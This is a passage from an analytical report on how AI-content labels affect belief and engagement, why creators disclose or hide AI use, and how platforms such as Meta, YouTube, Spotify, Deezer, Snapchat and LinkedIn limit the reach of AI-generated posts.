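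The labelling also differed. The German study labelled only half of the AI images, so participants saw several unlabelled fakes, and anyone who recognised one had a reason not to treat a missing label as proof that an image was real. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told the group with labels that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated. They told the group without labels that posts might contain AI images, which could have made that group warier of all posts and widened the gap between the groups. The medium may also matter, because Altay and Gilardi (2024) found no such spillover with text headlines.

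The effect on each post is small, but in a real feed there are far more unlabelled posts than labelled ones. The German estimates allow a rough calculation of when labels do more good than harm. Suppose a feed contains 100 AI-generated fakes. Each one that gets a label loses 0.091 points of belief, and each one that doesn't gains 0.019. If the platform labels 33 of them, which is the rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes on sensitive topics, belief falls by 3.0 points in total for the labelled ones and rises by 1.3 for the others. The picture changes if the feed also contains 100 real photographs with false captions and each of these gains 0.019 as well:

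| Share of AI fakes with a label | Change in total belief, 100 AI fakes only | Change in total belief, with 100 falsely captioned photographs added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 | +2.7 |
| 33% | −1.7 | +0.2 |
| 60% | −4.7 | −2.8 |
| 90% | −8.0 | −6.1 |

Labels break even at a coverage of about 17% in the first case and 35% in the second. These thresholds are illustrative. They are based on a spillover that stays the same size at any level of coverage, but people might rely less on the absence of a label if they often saw obvious fakes without one. They also leave out the benefit of people believing real photographs of real events more. Coverage still matters, because a platform that labels one fake in ten could leave its users slightly more gullible than if it labelled none, while labelling most fakes would clearly help.

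### Likes, shares and comments

In the largest study of engagement, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026), writing in the Journal of Consumer Research, analysed how people engaged with TikTok posts after the platform introduced its disclosure policy, then ran eight preregistered experiments. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a newsletter summary of the paper, the TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and posts with a disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes.

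The TikTok data can't fully separate the effect of the label from the effect of the AI content, because creators who start disclosing AI have often started using it too, and viewers might like the results less. The experiments address this by changing only what people learn about the post. They also found lower engagement, even when the posts were of the same quality.

Carney, Riveros and Tully argue that disclosing AI use makes viewers less inclined to like a post because it weakens parasocial connection, the one-sided bond that people feel with a creator they follow but have never met. Viewers infer from the label that the creator put in less effort, and so feel less connected to that person. In figures reported by Science Says, viewers rated the effort of creators who disclosed AI 15.6% lower and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The researchers ruled out several obvious alternative explanations,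 including doubts about quality, wariness of artificial content and a general dislike of AI.

If this explanation is right, the penalty should disappear when viewers think using the AI took work. It did disappear when the disclosure named a tool people saw as complex, such as Photoshop's Neural Filters. A general dislike of AI would not easily explain this result.

A Danish-led study fits the same account. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026), ran two experiments with 325 and 371 people, who viewed Instagram profiles labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from Copenhagen Business School, gives the approximate falls in emotional engagement compared with the human label:

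| Type of content | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | −24 percentage points | −46 percentage points |
| Factual, such as a product explanation | −13 percentage points | −27 percentage points |

People who follow a travel influencer want to share in a person's experience, so they lose more when the content is AI-generated than people looking for a product explanation, because an explanation can be just as useful whoever made it.

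These falls are several times larger than the one on TikTok. One reason is probably that they are based on how people said they felt, whereas Carney, Riveros and Tully counted likes, which people often give out of habit. The comparison group also saw a label stating that a human had made the content, which may have raised that group's engagement. Participants in a short experiment are also likely to notice a label that many TikTok users scroll past. A platform's loss is therefore likely to be nearer to TikTok's 7% or 8% than to the percentages in the table.

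Labels do not always reduce engagement. In the two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, people were a little less willing to like or share labelled posts (by 0.09 to 0.17 standard deviations), but the effect on commenting was not statistically significant. Gallegos and colleagues found no change in willingness to share their policy messages, which had no visible creator for readers to feel a bond with. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure raised engagement but lowered viewers' opinion of the quality. One possible reason is that engagement can include curiosity and complaints. For example, a platform that counts comments will record "this is fake" as interest.

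### Wording, detail and visibility

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a process label, "AI-generated", with a harm label, "Misleading", by showing each to a different group. The labels had almost identical effects on belief, at 0.091 and 0.093 points. But the smaller text under "Misleading" also told viewers that the post contained AI-generated media. The experiment therefore shows that adding the warning to this disclosure made almost no difference to belief, but it doesn't show whether a harm label would work equally well on its own.

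Stronger words seem to have stronger effects. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that in experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, adds that the labels about AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, while those that warned of harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. But Epstein and colleagues (2023), who tested different terms, found that people take "Manipulated" to mean that someone wanted to mislead them, so the label would be unfair to a baker who generates a picture of a wedding cake. A platform that wants the stronger effect therefore has to decide which posts are deceptive, which is difficult.

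More detailed labels can have mixed effects. LeeYouk describes research in which longer disclosures on news articles, explaining how the newsroom had used AI and who had checked the work, led more readers to check the sources. The disclosures also lowered trust and subscriptions, even though readers had said they preferred more detail. The stated reason for using AI matters too. In a study by Li and Lu, people responded better to AI-generated news pictures when the publisher said they protected someone's privacy than when it said they saved money.

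LeeYouk's system lets creators mark the parts of an image that AI changed and explain why. Fifteen viewers tried it on posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used the explanations to judge the posts and became more aware of images that were only partly AI-made, but those who liked the disclosure did not always trust what the picture showed. The group was far too small to measure an effect on belief, and creators could use such a system to appear more careful than they were. Creators who explain their effort might avoid the engagement penalty, but on most platforms nobody checks whether they put in the effort they describe.

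How easily people notice a label may matter more than its wording. Michael Wessel, a researcher on the Danish-led study, points out that the study measured how people respond once they have seen a label, and that many platforms use labels that are easy to miss. Laboratory results are therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of a small grey "AI info" tag. A platform can make sure people notice a label by covering the post until they tap to see it. Similarly, LeeYouk's system blurs the generated parts of an image and shows the creator's explanation on top until the viewer chooses to reveal them.

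Covering a labeled post until the viewer taps it would probably strengthen the label's unwanted effects along with the wanted ones. In experiments by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, people who learned only after seeing emotional content that AI had enhanced it reacted about 13 percentage points less negatively than people who saw the label from the start. The delay made no difference for content that was entirely AI-generated. Because a cover discloses the use of AI as early as possible, a photographer who used it to tidy the background would probably face the full negative reaction. Every viewer also has to make an extra tap, which will soon become automatic if half the feed is covered. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a realistic video of an explosion during a war than for a retouched portrait.

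Platforms can also label genuine content. When Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" marks to some headlines, the extra trust in headlines without a warning disappeared, because people no longer read a missing warning as approval. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" in the description of some videos whose C2PA metadata confirms it. Coverage is again a problem because most real photographs have no such record. If viewers came to expect one, they might doubt a genuine picture from a witness with an old phone.

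### A cost to some and the purpose for others

Labels work best for telling people that a realistic picture isn't a record of an event, provided that people notice them and most similar pictures are labelled too. A platform can expect labels to lower belief in labelled fakes somewhat, but not to make users better at judging claims or labelled arguments less persuasive.

Whether the fall in engagement counts as a side effect depends on whose interests are considered. Creators who disclose honestly lose engagement that dishonest competitors keep, which gives people a reason not to disclose. A health agency that illustrates sound vaccine advice with a generated picture could be believed less and get fewer likes, judging by how people treated true claims with labelled images in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

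The same fall in likes can be a correction from the viewer's point of view. Someone who likes a travel video because they admire the person who made the trip has been misled if there was no trip, and withdrawing the like corrects their response, while viewers who care only about the scenery can still like the video. The experiments on effort support this reading, since people reacted to what they learned about the creator from the label even though the post was equally good.

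Platforms earn money from attention, which gives them a reason to prefer labels that few people notice. Wessel argues that many platforms deliberately make labels hard to see, to satisfy transparency rules at little cost. This is an interpretation of their motives, and YouTube's move to more prominent labels in May 2026 is a counterexample.

The TikTok result suggests that the label penalty is too small to discourage AI slop as much as people worried about crowding out may hope. In the earlier example of a generated clip that costs five cents to make and earns 50 cents on average, an 8% fall in income would cut the profit from 45 cents to 41. Even if a label halved the income, the clip would still make 20 cents. The loss could grow if a recommender system responds to fewer likes by showing the clip to fewer people, but a creator who can make hundreds more at the same cost has little reason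 to stop. The penalty would do more harm to someone who spent a day filming and used AI for one scene, because an 8% loss could wipe out a thin profit.

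## Why creators disclose or hide their use of AI

If a label reduces a post's likes by 7% or 8%, as the TikTok study found, a creator who hides the use of AI keeps likes that an honest competitor loses. Whether hiding it benefits the creator depends on how often the platform catches it and on the consequences. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice, which can be used to work out how strict a disclosure rule must be before creators do better by disclosing.

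### What a creator weighs

Each creator in the model makes one post, by hand or with AI. A hand-made post brings in revenue of 1 and costs *c* to make. An AI post brings in *v*, so a *v* of 1.2 means 20% more revenue than a hand-made post. AI lowers the cost to δ × *c*, which is a 40% saving if δ is 0.6. The platform keeps a share *r* of all revenue.

Viewers value a labelled post at a fraction *f* of its unlabelled value, so if a label lowers a post's value by 8%, *f* is 0.92. This fraction differs between creators because some audiences mind AI much more than others. The platform catches hidden AI use with probability β. When it does, it adds the label and imposes a penalty *p*, and viewers who realise the creator hid it value the post less again, by a factor *k*.

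| Choice | Creator's expected profit |
|---|---|
| Make the post by hand | (1 − *r*) − *c* |
| Use AI and disclose it | (1 − *r*) × *fv* − δ*c* |
| Use AI and hide it | (1 − *r*) × [(1 − β)*v* + β(*fkv* − *p*)] − δ*c* |

Both AI strategies have the same production cost and the same commission, so these cancel when we compare them. Disclosing is at least as profitable as hiding when *fv* ≥ (1 − β)*v* + β(*fkv* − *p*). Dividing by *v* and collecting the β terms gives:

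β ≥ (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *fk* + *p*/*v*)

The top of the fraction is what a creator loses by disclosing AI use. The bottom is how much worse off a creator who hides it is if caught than if not. If the second loss is ten times the first, the platform needs to catch only one in ten posts that hide AI use.

### A label that costs 8%

If a video would earn its creator $100 without a label, disclosing AI use reduces that to $92. Hiding it earns the full $100 if the platform doesn't notice. If the platform does, the label reduces earnings by 8% and the loss of trust reduces the rest by a fifth, leaving $73.60. (The fifth is a value Wu and colleagues use in their charts, not a measurement.) Getting caught therefore costs the creator $26.40, while disclosing costs $8. Hiding earns less on average than disclosing once the platform catches more than about 30% of hidden posts (8/26.40), even if it imposes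 no further penalty.

A $50 penalty lowers the threshold detection rate to about 10%. If the platform catches one hidden post in ten, getting caught must cost the creator at least $80 to offset the $8 gain. Lost trust accounts for $26.40 of that, so the penalty must be at least $53.60.

The threshold rises quickly if viewers mind the label more:

| Cost of the label | Detection rate needed, no penalty | With a penalty of a quarter of the post's value | If a caught creator loses all the post's earnings |
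|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 30% | 16% | 8% |
| 20% | 56% | 33% | 20% |
| 40% | 77% | 52% | 40% |

In the last column, the detection rate needed equals the share of earnings a post loses by being labelled. A post can lose no more than it earns, so a platform that punishes only the post can't lower the required rate any further. Disclosure rules are therefore weakest where the audience cares most about AI, as with personal travel content.

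Detection rates in practice are uncertain. Platforms labelled 61% of the files in an upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, but nobody had tried to disguise those files. Of the deepfakes the same researchers found on sensitive topics, a third had a label, and creators had probably added some of those labels themselves. Judging by that small sample, platforms catch at most about a third of the deepfakes that creators don't disclose. At that rate, a creator who expects to lose 8% from a label is slightly better off disclosing, while one who expects to lose 20% is better off hiding the use of AI unless being caught also brings a penalty.

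Even the 30% threshold depends on viewers knowing who added the label. TikTok's wording shows whether the creator or the company did, but X's doesn't. If viewers can't tell, getting caught causes no extra loss of trust (*k* is 1), and a creator who is caught earns the same $92 as one who disclosed. Without a penalty, hiding AI use then earns more on average than disclosing it at any detection rate below 100%.

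### When a disclosure rule pays the platform

Wu and colleagues compare mandatory disclosure with a simpler policy, in which the platform doesn't ask creators to disclose AI use, labels whatever its detector flags and punishes nobody. The platform earns a share of revenue but gains nothing from creators' cost savings, so it loses money when some creators switch to AI to cut costs even though their viewers dislike it. A disclosure rule discourages those creators in particular, because they lose the most from a label.

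The charts in the paper use a detection rate of 60%, a commission of 30% and a hand-made post that costs half of what it brings in. If AI also cuts production costs by 40%, and the platform chooses its most profitable penalty in each case, the paper's equations give the following results. Arrows run from detection alone to mandatory disclosure, and percentages with a plus or minus sign are changes between the two.

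| Revenue of an AI post (hand-made = 1) | Creators using AI | Unlabelled AI posts, share of all posts | Platform revenue | Creators' total profit | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18% → 11% | 7% → 0% | +1.8% | −1.0% | +1.5% |
| 1.0 | 48% → 29% | 19% → 0% | +2.9% | −7.7% | no change |
| 1.5 | 87% → 63% | 35% → 9% | −2.6% | −20.5% | −8.3% |

At these values, the platform gains from a disclosure rule when an AI post brings in between about 0.71 and 1.29 times as much as a hand-made one. Above that range, AI work is good enough that the label mainly puts viewers off posts they would have enjoyed. Below it, nobody uses AI in Wu and colleagues' equations, so the platform earns the same with or without the rule, although they describe it as preferring not to have one.

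The cost saving has to be moderate too. If an AI post brings in 1.2 times as much as a hand-made one, a disclosure rule benefits the platform only when AI cuts costs by roughly 28% to 91%. With a smaller saving, most creators who use AI do so because their audience responds well to it, so the platform has little reason to discourage them. If AI is nearly free, everyone uses it when the platform relies on detection alone. A disclosure rule then sends about a quarter of creators back to working by hand, but it also labels every post by the rest, including the 40% that the detector would have missed. The platform loses more from those labels than it gains from the creators who switch back.

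Creators as a group always lose under the rule. With detection alone, a creator who uses AI has a 40% chance of escaping the label and risks no penalty. The rule makes that creator choose between a certain label and risking a penalty to try to avoid it. Nobody in the model is better off, and creators who never use AI are no worse off.

The paper's main warning about strict rules is that they can lower quality, as in the last row. AI posts there are worth 1.5 times as much as hand-made ones, but the rule sends about a quarter of all creators back to working by hand. The platform's best penalty changes as AI improves. When AI posts match hand-made ones, a small penalty is enough to stop all hiding. When they are worth 1.5 times as much, the platform chooses a moderate penalty and tolerates 21% of creators hiding their AI use, because a harsher one would drive away too much good work. Once AI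 posts are worth about twice as much, the best penalty is zero.

Under mandatory disclosure, better detection of hidden AI use leaves the platform's profit in the model unchanged, or lowers it once AI work is good enough. If this holds in practice, platforms have little commercial reason to pay for detection, and pressure to do so would have to come from laws, advertisers or users.

### How far to trust these results

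Wu and colleagues assume that a label reduces a post's value by anywhere from 0% to 100%, spread evenly across creators, for an average loss of 50%. If most creators faced a loss as small as the one on TikTok and platforms really caught 60% of undisclosed AI posts, almost everyone would disclose without any penalty. But two-thirds of the deepfakes in the audit had no label, so something else must explain why. Detection may be much worse for people who try to evade it, creators may expect no penalty, or many may forget or misread the rule. In the last case, a reminder at upload would help more than a fine.

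The model assumes that each creator makes one post, which is a serious simplification for AI slop because a person with a generator can publish hundreds of clips. Extra posts in the model also don't take viewers from anyone else's, so it leaves out crowding out and any benefit that human illustrators or musicians might get from a rule that reduces the supply of AI work. The finding that creators lose as a group may still be right for those who use AI, but it is weak evidence about the people whom disclosure rules are often meant to protect.

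Creators who post more undisclosed AI content are also more likely to be caught. At a detection rate of 10%, someone who posts 20 undisclosed AI clips has an 88% chance of being caught at least once and a 61% chance of being caught at least twice. Sanctions that build up over an account's history can therefore deter hiding even if the detector is poor, provided the account is worth keeping. They are a stronger deterrent for an established creator, who would lose years of followers, than for a slop producer, who can open another account the same day.

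The paper also treats revenue as a measure of quality. This is reasonable for a good tutorial that people watch to the end, but a fabricated video of a disaster can earn a lot because it deceives people. In the model, such a video is high-quality work, and a rule that discourages it reduces quality. A more careful reading is that strict disclosure rules can suppress AI work that attracts attention, some of which is good.

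False positives do no harm in the model, because human creators always win an appeal immediately and for free. A detector that is right 60% of the time would flag 40% of hand-made posts, and someone would have to review them all. Viewers in the model also never become suspicious of unlabelled posts, however many are AI-generated. If they did, creators would gain less from hiding their use of AI, and people who work by hand would lose too. Platforms also can't always choose between the two policies, as India already requires large platforms to ask uploaders about synthetic content.

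### Meta's penalty for a missing label

Meta has chosen to punish undisclosed AI use but not disclosed use. Under its older rule for realistic video and audio, creators who omitted a label could face unspecified "penalties". Instagram's optional "AI creator" label did not affect reach when it appeared in May 2026, and Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* pointed out that the company could have required the label or limited accounts that refused to use it.

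On 31 August Instagram restricted profiles that feature an AI-generated person without an "AI-generated" label. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, these profiles become "non-recommendable", which also makes it harder to earn money from them. People who use AI tools but appear as themselves don't need the label. The rule doesn't cover other AI slop, as Bell (2026) noted in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*.

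An AI persona has more reason to hide its use of AI than most accounts do. MediaPost cites a New York Times investigation that found hundreds of AI-generated wellness creators who posed as humans while promoting health supplements. A testimonial from a persona without a body is worth very little, so such an account could lose far more than 8% if it were labeled. By the same reasoning as in the table, the penalty for hiding should apply to the whole account, because losing the reach of one post would be too small a threat.

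Meta's rule of 2 December covers individual posts. When Meta detects a realistic AI-generated image, video or audio clip without the required label, it can remove the post from Instagram's Explore page, Reels suggestions and recommendations in the main feed, so that only existing followers may see it. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta notifies the creator, who can make the post eligible for recommendation again by adding the label or asking for a review. Instagram can stop recommending accounts that break the rule repeatedly. According to EconoTimes, the required label doesn't in itself reduce a post's reach.

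How much this penalty deters hiding depends on when Meta detects the video and how quickly the creator responds. Suppose the $100 video earns $80 from people who don't follow the account. If Meta catches it at upload and the creator never responds, the video earns $20, and hiding stops paying at a detection rate of 10% (8/80). But a creator who adds the label within an hour would earn close to $92, about the same as by disclosing at the start. The detection threshold is then almost 100%, so it makes sense to hide AI use every time and add the label only after a notification. If Meta finds it a week later, the video has already earned most of its money, so the penalty is again close to zero.

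Allowing late disclosure is still sensible, since many creators who leave out the label do so by mistake. But it means that only the sanction for repeat offenders can deter people who hide AI use on purpose. An account with 20 such videos a month would lose about $1,470 a month if the platform stopped recommending it, as much as it could gain by hiding AI in more than 180 videos. How many violations trigger this sanction and how long it lasts will therefore matter more than the limit on any single post.

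The same rule gives human creators a reason to label real work as AI-made. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson expects stricter enforcement to produce more false positives. A photographer whose real picture loses its recommendations can wait for a review or falsely declare that AI made it. If the picture would have earned $20 from recommendations during the wait, a false declaration that costs $8 is cheaper. Some photographers may add the label in advance as a precaution. In either case, Meta would have no appeal on record to show that its detector was wrong.

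Meta can only punish what it detects, and it has said that it can't label all AI-generated content. The December rule is too new for there to be evidence of its effects. A useful test would compare how often creators add the label themselves before and after 2 December, with still images, which the rule newly covers, counted separately from video.

### YouTube's promise on disclosure

In October 2026, YouTube's help page still told creators that disclosing AI use "won't limit a video's audience or impact its eligibility to earn money". YouTube had repeated this promise in a slightly narrower form when it introduced automatic labels in May, saying that a label "alone" doesn't change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money.

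YouTube's promise covers only what the company does to labelled videos. If viewers like or finish a labelled video less often, a recommender system that relies on those signals will show it to fewer people, even if YouTube adds no penalty. The promise also doesn't protect mass-produced videos, which YouTube excludes from payment under a separate rule, whether or not their creators disclose AI use.

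YouTube and Meta therefore treat honest creators in much the same way, but differ in how they treat creators who hide their use of AI. On YouTube, a video with hidden AI use keeps its reach, and only people who repeatedly fail to disclose risk a penalty, so *p* is zero for a first offence. The creator can also usually remove an automatic label. Meta's rule makes hiding riskier, but does more harm to people whom it wrongly accuses.

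Cao objects that promises like YouTube's leave the economics of AI-generated content as they were, so human creators get no relief from cheap competition. This is a fair criticism of labels as a way to prevent crowding out, but any penalty a platform attaches to disclosure also rewards hiding. Suppose a platform showed labelled posts to 30% fewer people, in addition to the 8% creators already lose through viewers' reactions. An honest creator's $92 would fall to about $64. Even if creators lost all the income from hidden posts that were caught, the platform would have to catch 36% of them, instead of 8%, to keep hiding from being more profitable than disclosure. Spotify has faced this problem since September 2026, when it introduced a rule under which disclosure itself can reduce a track's reach.

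## How ranking rules reduce the reach of AI-generated content

Since September 2026, Spotify has by default excluded artists from its recommendations if they disclose that the face on their profile is AI-generated. Several other platforms now limit the reach of AI-generated content, but the triggers differ. Deezer targets AI-generated music, Spotify targets artists who aren't real people, and LinkedIn targets generic posts. TikTok and Pinterest leave the choice to their users. Deezer and LinkedIn report encouraging results, but their figures don't show how much the rules changed what people see or whether human creators benefited.

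### Four ways to cut reach

The mildest method is to lower a post's score in the recommender system. The effect depends on the scores of competing posts. Suppose a user looks at only two posts, and the three candidates score 0.12, 0.10 and 0.06. Cutting the middle score by 30% leaves that post in second place, because 0.07 is still higher than 0.06. Halving the score to 0.05 moves the post to third, so the user never sees it.

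Making a post ineligible for recommendation is harsher than downranking it, because the platform then never recommends it to strangers, however high it would have scored. An account with a million followers can still reach them, but a new account set up to post slop has no followers and depends on recommendations for its audience.

Exclusion can therefore hurt slop producers far more than a label does. In the earlier example, a generated clip costs five cents to make and earns 50 cents on average. If a platform excludes every clip it catches, and excluded clips earn nothing, the producer makes no profit once the platform catches 90% of them. At 61%, the rate at which platforms labelled files in the September upload test, each clip would still make 14 to 15 cents in profit on average.

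A platform can also exclude AI-generated content by default and show it to users who opt in, or include it by default and offer a filter. The choice of default matters a lot if few people change their settings. Suppose one user in twenty does. A filter that halves the AI content those users see cuts total AI views by 2.5%, while exclusion by default, with the same one in twenty opting back in, cuts them by 95%.

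| Platform | What triggers the rule | Effect | Who can still find the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | A detector finds that AI made the whole track | No algorithmic recommendations or editorial playlists | People who search for it |
| Snapchat | AI made the whole video | No recommendations in Spotlight | Existing followers |
| Spotify, AI Persona rule | The artist's public identity is AI-generated | No recommendations by default | Followers and people who search |
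| Spotify, slop and spam filter | Listener behaviour, upload patterns, metadata and AI detectors | No recommendations | People who search |
| LinkedIn | The post is generic | No recommendations | Connections and followers |
| TikTok | The user's own setting | Less AI-generated content in that user's feed | Everyone else |
| Pinterest | The user's own setting for each category | Less AI-generated content in that user's feed | Everyone else |

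### Rules based on AI origin

Deezer has kept AI-generated music out of its algorithmic recommendations and editors' playlists since it introduced its detector in January 2025. This rule leaves the tracks in the catalogue, but in July 2026 Deezer said it would take down any that people use for streaming fraud or that nobody has streamed for at least six months. Listeners can hide AI-generated songs altogether, according to *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026).

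The rule covers songs made entirely with generators such as Suno, Udio or Riffusion. According to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), the system doesn't typically tag songs made partly with AI. This distinction may be hard to apply. In the test of mixed songs described earlier, a detector classified 99% of songs with a real voice over decoded backing as fully AI-generated. If Deezer's system behaves similarly, a singer who records over a generated backing track could lose recommendations even though the rule isn't meant to cover her song.

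Snap, the company behind Snapchat, adopted a similar rule in July 2026. Its *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026) announced that "wholly AI-generated videos will no longer be eligible for recommendation on Spotlight". People can still upload them, but The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight* notes that Snapchat will show them only to people who already follow the creator. This is a severe limit because Spotlight accounted for over 40% of the time people spent viewing content on Snapchat in the second quarter of 2025.

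PPC Land points out that Snap's announcement doesn't say how much editing makes a video count as AI-generated, how Snap detects AI, or whether it treats other companies' tools like its own. Stock footage with a synthetic voice-over might or might not count. The word "wholly" may also let slop producers avoid the rule by adding two seconds of filmed footage to every clip.

Snap reported that the number of people contributing to Spotlight had risen by more than 120% in a year. Nearly all of that growth came before the rule, so the rule can't have caused it. The growth may help explain why Snap was able to adopt the rule, because a feed with plenty of videos made by people loses less by excluding AI-generated ones. Snap has not published the number or share of videos that the rule affects.

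Record companies want similar limits on music charts, which also help listeners find songs. In July 2026 a coalition of the three major labels and several independents proposed keeping AI-made recordings off official charts unless they are lawful, "substantially human-made" and free of suspected stream manipulation. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge* reports that IFPI, the recording industry's international body, has begun applying these principles to charts it runs.

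### Did Deezer's rule keep AI music unheard?

Deezer received about 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, roughly a tenth of all deliveries. By June 2026 it received about 90,000 a day, more than half of deliveries at the peak. Yet these tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer attributes this to its rule excluding them from recommendations, which it says drastically limits their reach.

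Much of the gap between uploads and streams would probably exist without the rule. The upload figure counts only new tracks, while the stream figure includes listening to every older song in the catalogue. New songs by unknown artists also tend to get few listeners, whether or not they are AI-generated. Deezer reports that most AI-generated tracks are never streamed, but this would be more informative if compared with the same figure for human-made tracks by equally unknown artists.

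The rule also can't affect most streams of AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85% of these streams were fraudulent in 2025, and software that plays tracks to collect royalties doesn't need recommendations. If the same share holds for 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks, the only part the rule could have reduced, comes to between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer had put the AI share of streams at about 0.5% in September 2025, so the share has at least doubled even though AI tracks were excluded from recommendations during that time. The increase could be due to more fraud, to a detector that recognises more generators and therefore counts more tracks, or to listeners discovering AI songs elsewhere, for example in TikTok videos.

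Apple Music is a rough comparison because it has announced no rule that excludes AI music from recommendations, though it has its own software for identifying such music. Its vice-president Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI" but made up less than 0.5% of listening, AppleInsider reported. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*, Apple asks distributors to declare AI use but doesn't yet show listeners those declarations, and it removes an AI song if most of its plays come from manipulation.

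AI music also gets very little listening on Apple Music, which doesn't have Deezer's rule, so the rule may be only a minor reason for the low figure at Deezer. Most people may just keep playing artists they know. But the two services differ in other ways. Apple Music's editors choose much of what it features, and AppleInsider reports that Apple has warned labels that they will do better with music that uses less AI. Apple may therefore favour human music without formally excluding AI music. The companies also use different detectors, and Deezer's higher figure includes fraudulent plays, while Apple hasn't said whether its own does.

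The effect of a rule like Deezer's depends on what share of streams comes from recommendations and what share of those streams would otherwise go to AI tracks. If recommendations produced 30% of streams and AI tracks would have taken 5% of those, the rule would lower AI's share of all streams by 1.5 percentage points. If AI tracks would have taken only 0.5%, the reduction would be 0.15 points, too small to matter to most musicians.

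Deezer could test whether listeners skip AI music when its system recommends it. It could leave a random 5% of newly detected AI tracks, about 4,500 a day, eligible for recommendation and compare their genuine streams with those of the excluded tracks after three months. The drawback is that the test would expose listeners to some AI music. No streaming service appears to have published such a test.

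### Rules based on the artist's identity

Spotify announced its AI Persona badge on 11 August 2026 and began displaying it in mid-September. The badge marks artists whose public identity (the name and images on the profile) may be AI-generated and does not represent a real person. It appears on the profile, in search results and next to tracks in playlists. By default, Spotify leaves these artists out of its editorial and algorithmic recommendations, although listeners who follow an AI persona may still get its music.

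Artists can declare an AI persona on Spotify. The company's staff also look for undeclared ones, using what it calls "AI investigative tools". The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles* reports that these profiles get a different badge, "Likely AI Persona", and that reviewers work through them in order of audience size. Spotify has started with artists above a certain audience threshold so that the badges cover most of the profiles people visit. Spotify notifies the artists it flags, who can then declare the persona or appeal.

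Appeals should work better here than for most AI detection. A musician accused of not being a real person can point to concerts, interviews or an identity document, whereas someone accused of generating a short text usually has no evidence. Spotify gives a similar reason for its choice, saying that artists use AI in many ways and to varying degrees, but that it thinks it can clearly determine whether a profile represents an actual human.

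The badge therefore says nothing about how the music was made, and Spotify's rule and Deezer's treat the same artists quite differently:

| Artist | Deezer's origin rule | Spotify's AI Persona rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real person who uploads wholly generated songs | Excluded | Not excluded |
| AI-generated photorealistic singer, songs written and recorded by people | Not excluded | Excluded |
| AI-generated photorealistic singer, wholly generated songs | Excluded | Excluded |
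| AI-generated cartoon singer, wholly generated songs | Excluded | Excluded only if the artist declares it |

The last row follows from Spotify's plan to look for photorealistic identities. A producer could avoid review by replacing a lifelike portrait with a drawing. The AI Persona rule protects listeners from mistaking an invented person for a real one, but it does less to protect musicians from competing generated songs. Spotify can still stop recommending those songs under its separate slop and spam filter.

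Spotify's rule also gives owners a reason to hide their personas. If a persona earns $1,000 a month, $600 of it from recommendations, declaring it cuts the income to $400 at once. An owner who says nothing keeps the extra $600 a month until Spotify's reviewers find the profile, which adds up to $3,600 if that takes six months. Spotify has described no further penalty for hiding. Listeners who tap the badge can see whether the artist declared the persona, but few may look or care.

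This is the reverse of Meta's approach, which reduces the reach of undisclosed AI personas but not of labeled ones. Spotify is more lenient about AI use in making songs. Cao notes that it doesn't downrank music because its makers responsibly disclose using AI, and it receives tens of thousands of AI credits a day. Artists' willingness to disclose AI use when it doesn't hurt their ranking is weak evidence that they will disclose an AI persona when doing so loses them recommendations.

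### Rules based on quality

LinkedIn tries to identify generic posts with a system trained on posts that its editors had sorted. Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore* reports that the system targets engagement bait, recycled "thought leadership" and other posts that lack originality. LinkedIn stops recommending these posts, but an author's connections and followers can still see them. The company welcomes AI-assisted posts that contain original ideas.

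In practice, LinkedIn acts against obvious signs of AI writing, such as the "it's not X, it's Y" construction, as well as low quality. A thoughtful post polished by a chatbot could therefore lose reach because of its phrasing, and the rule might miss a dull handwritten post that avoids the usual clichés.

LinkedIn has a practical reason to limit the reach of AI-generated content. Entrepreneur quotes LinkedIn's executive editor, Laura Lorenzetti, as saying that content creation on the site is up 14% in a year, which she links partly to AI. If people spend the same total time reading, the average post gets about 12% less attention.

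In August 2026, a few weeks after LinkedIn introduced its "seems like AI slop" button, Srinivasan reported that views of posts the company classified as slop had fallen by 40%. He credited user reports and improved detection. TechSpot points out that the figure covers only posts LinkedIn had already classified, so it doesn't show whether people are publishing less AI-generated content.

It is also a poor guide to how much slop people read. If members view 100 slop posts and LinkedIn's software recognises half of them, a 40% fall in views of the recognised posts cuts those views from 50 to 30. Views of the other 50 don't change, so total slop views fall by only 20%. If a fifth of the posts that fill the gap are also slop, the fall is 16%.

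LinkedIn updated its classifiers during the same period, so it may have counted different kinds of posts as slop before and after. People posting may also have learned which phrases to avoid. If their rewritten posts got past the classifiers, views of classified slop would fall without any improvement in the feed. August is also a quiet month for many offices, and if people read less overall, the number of slop views would fall even if their share stayed the same.

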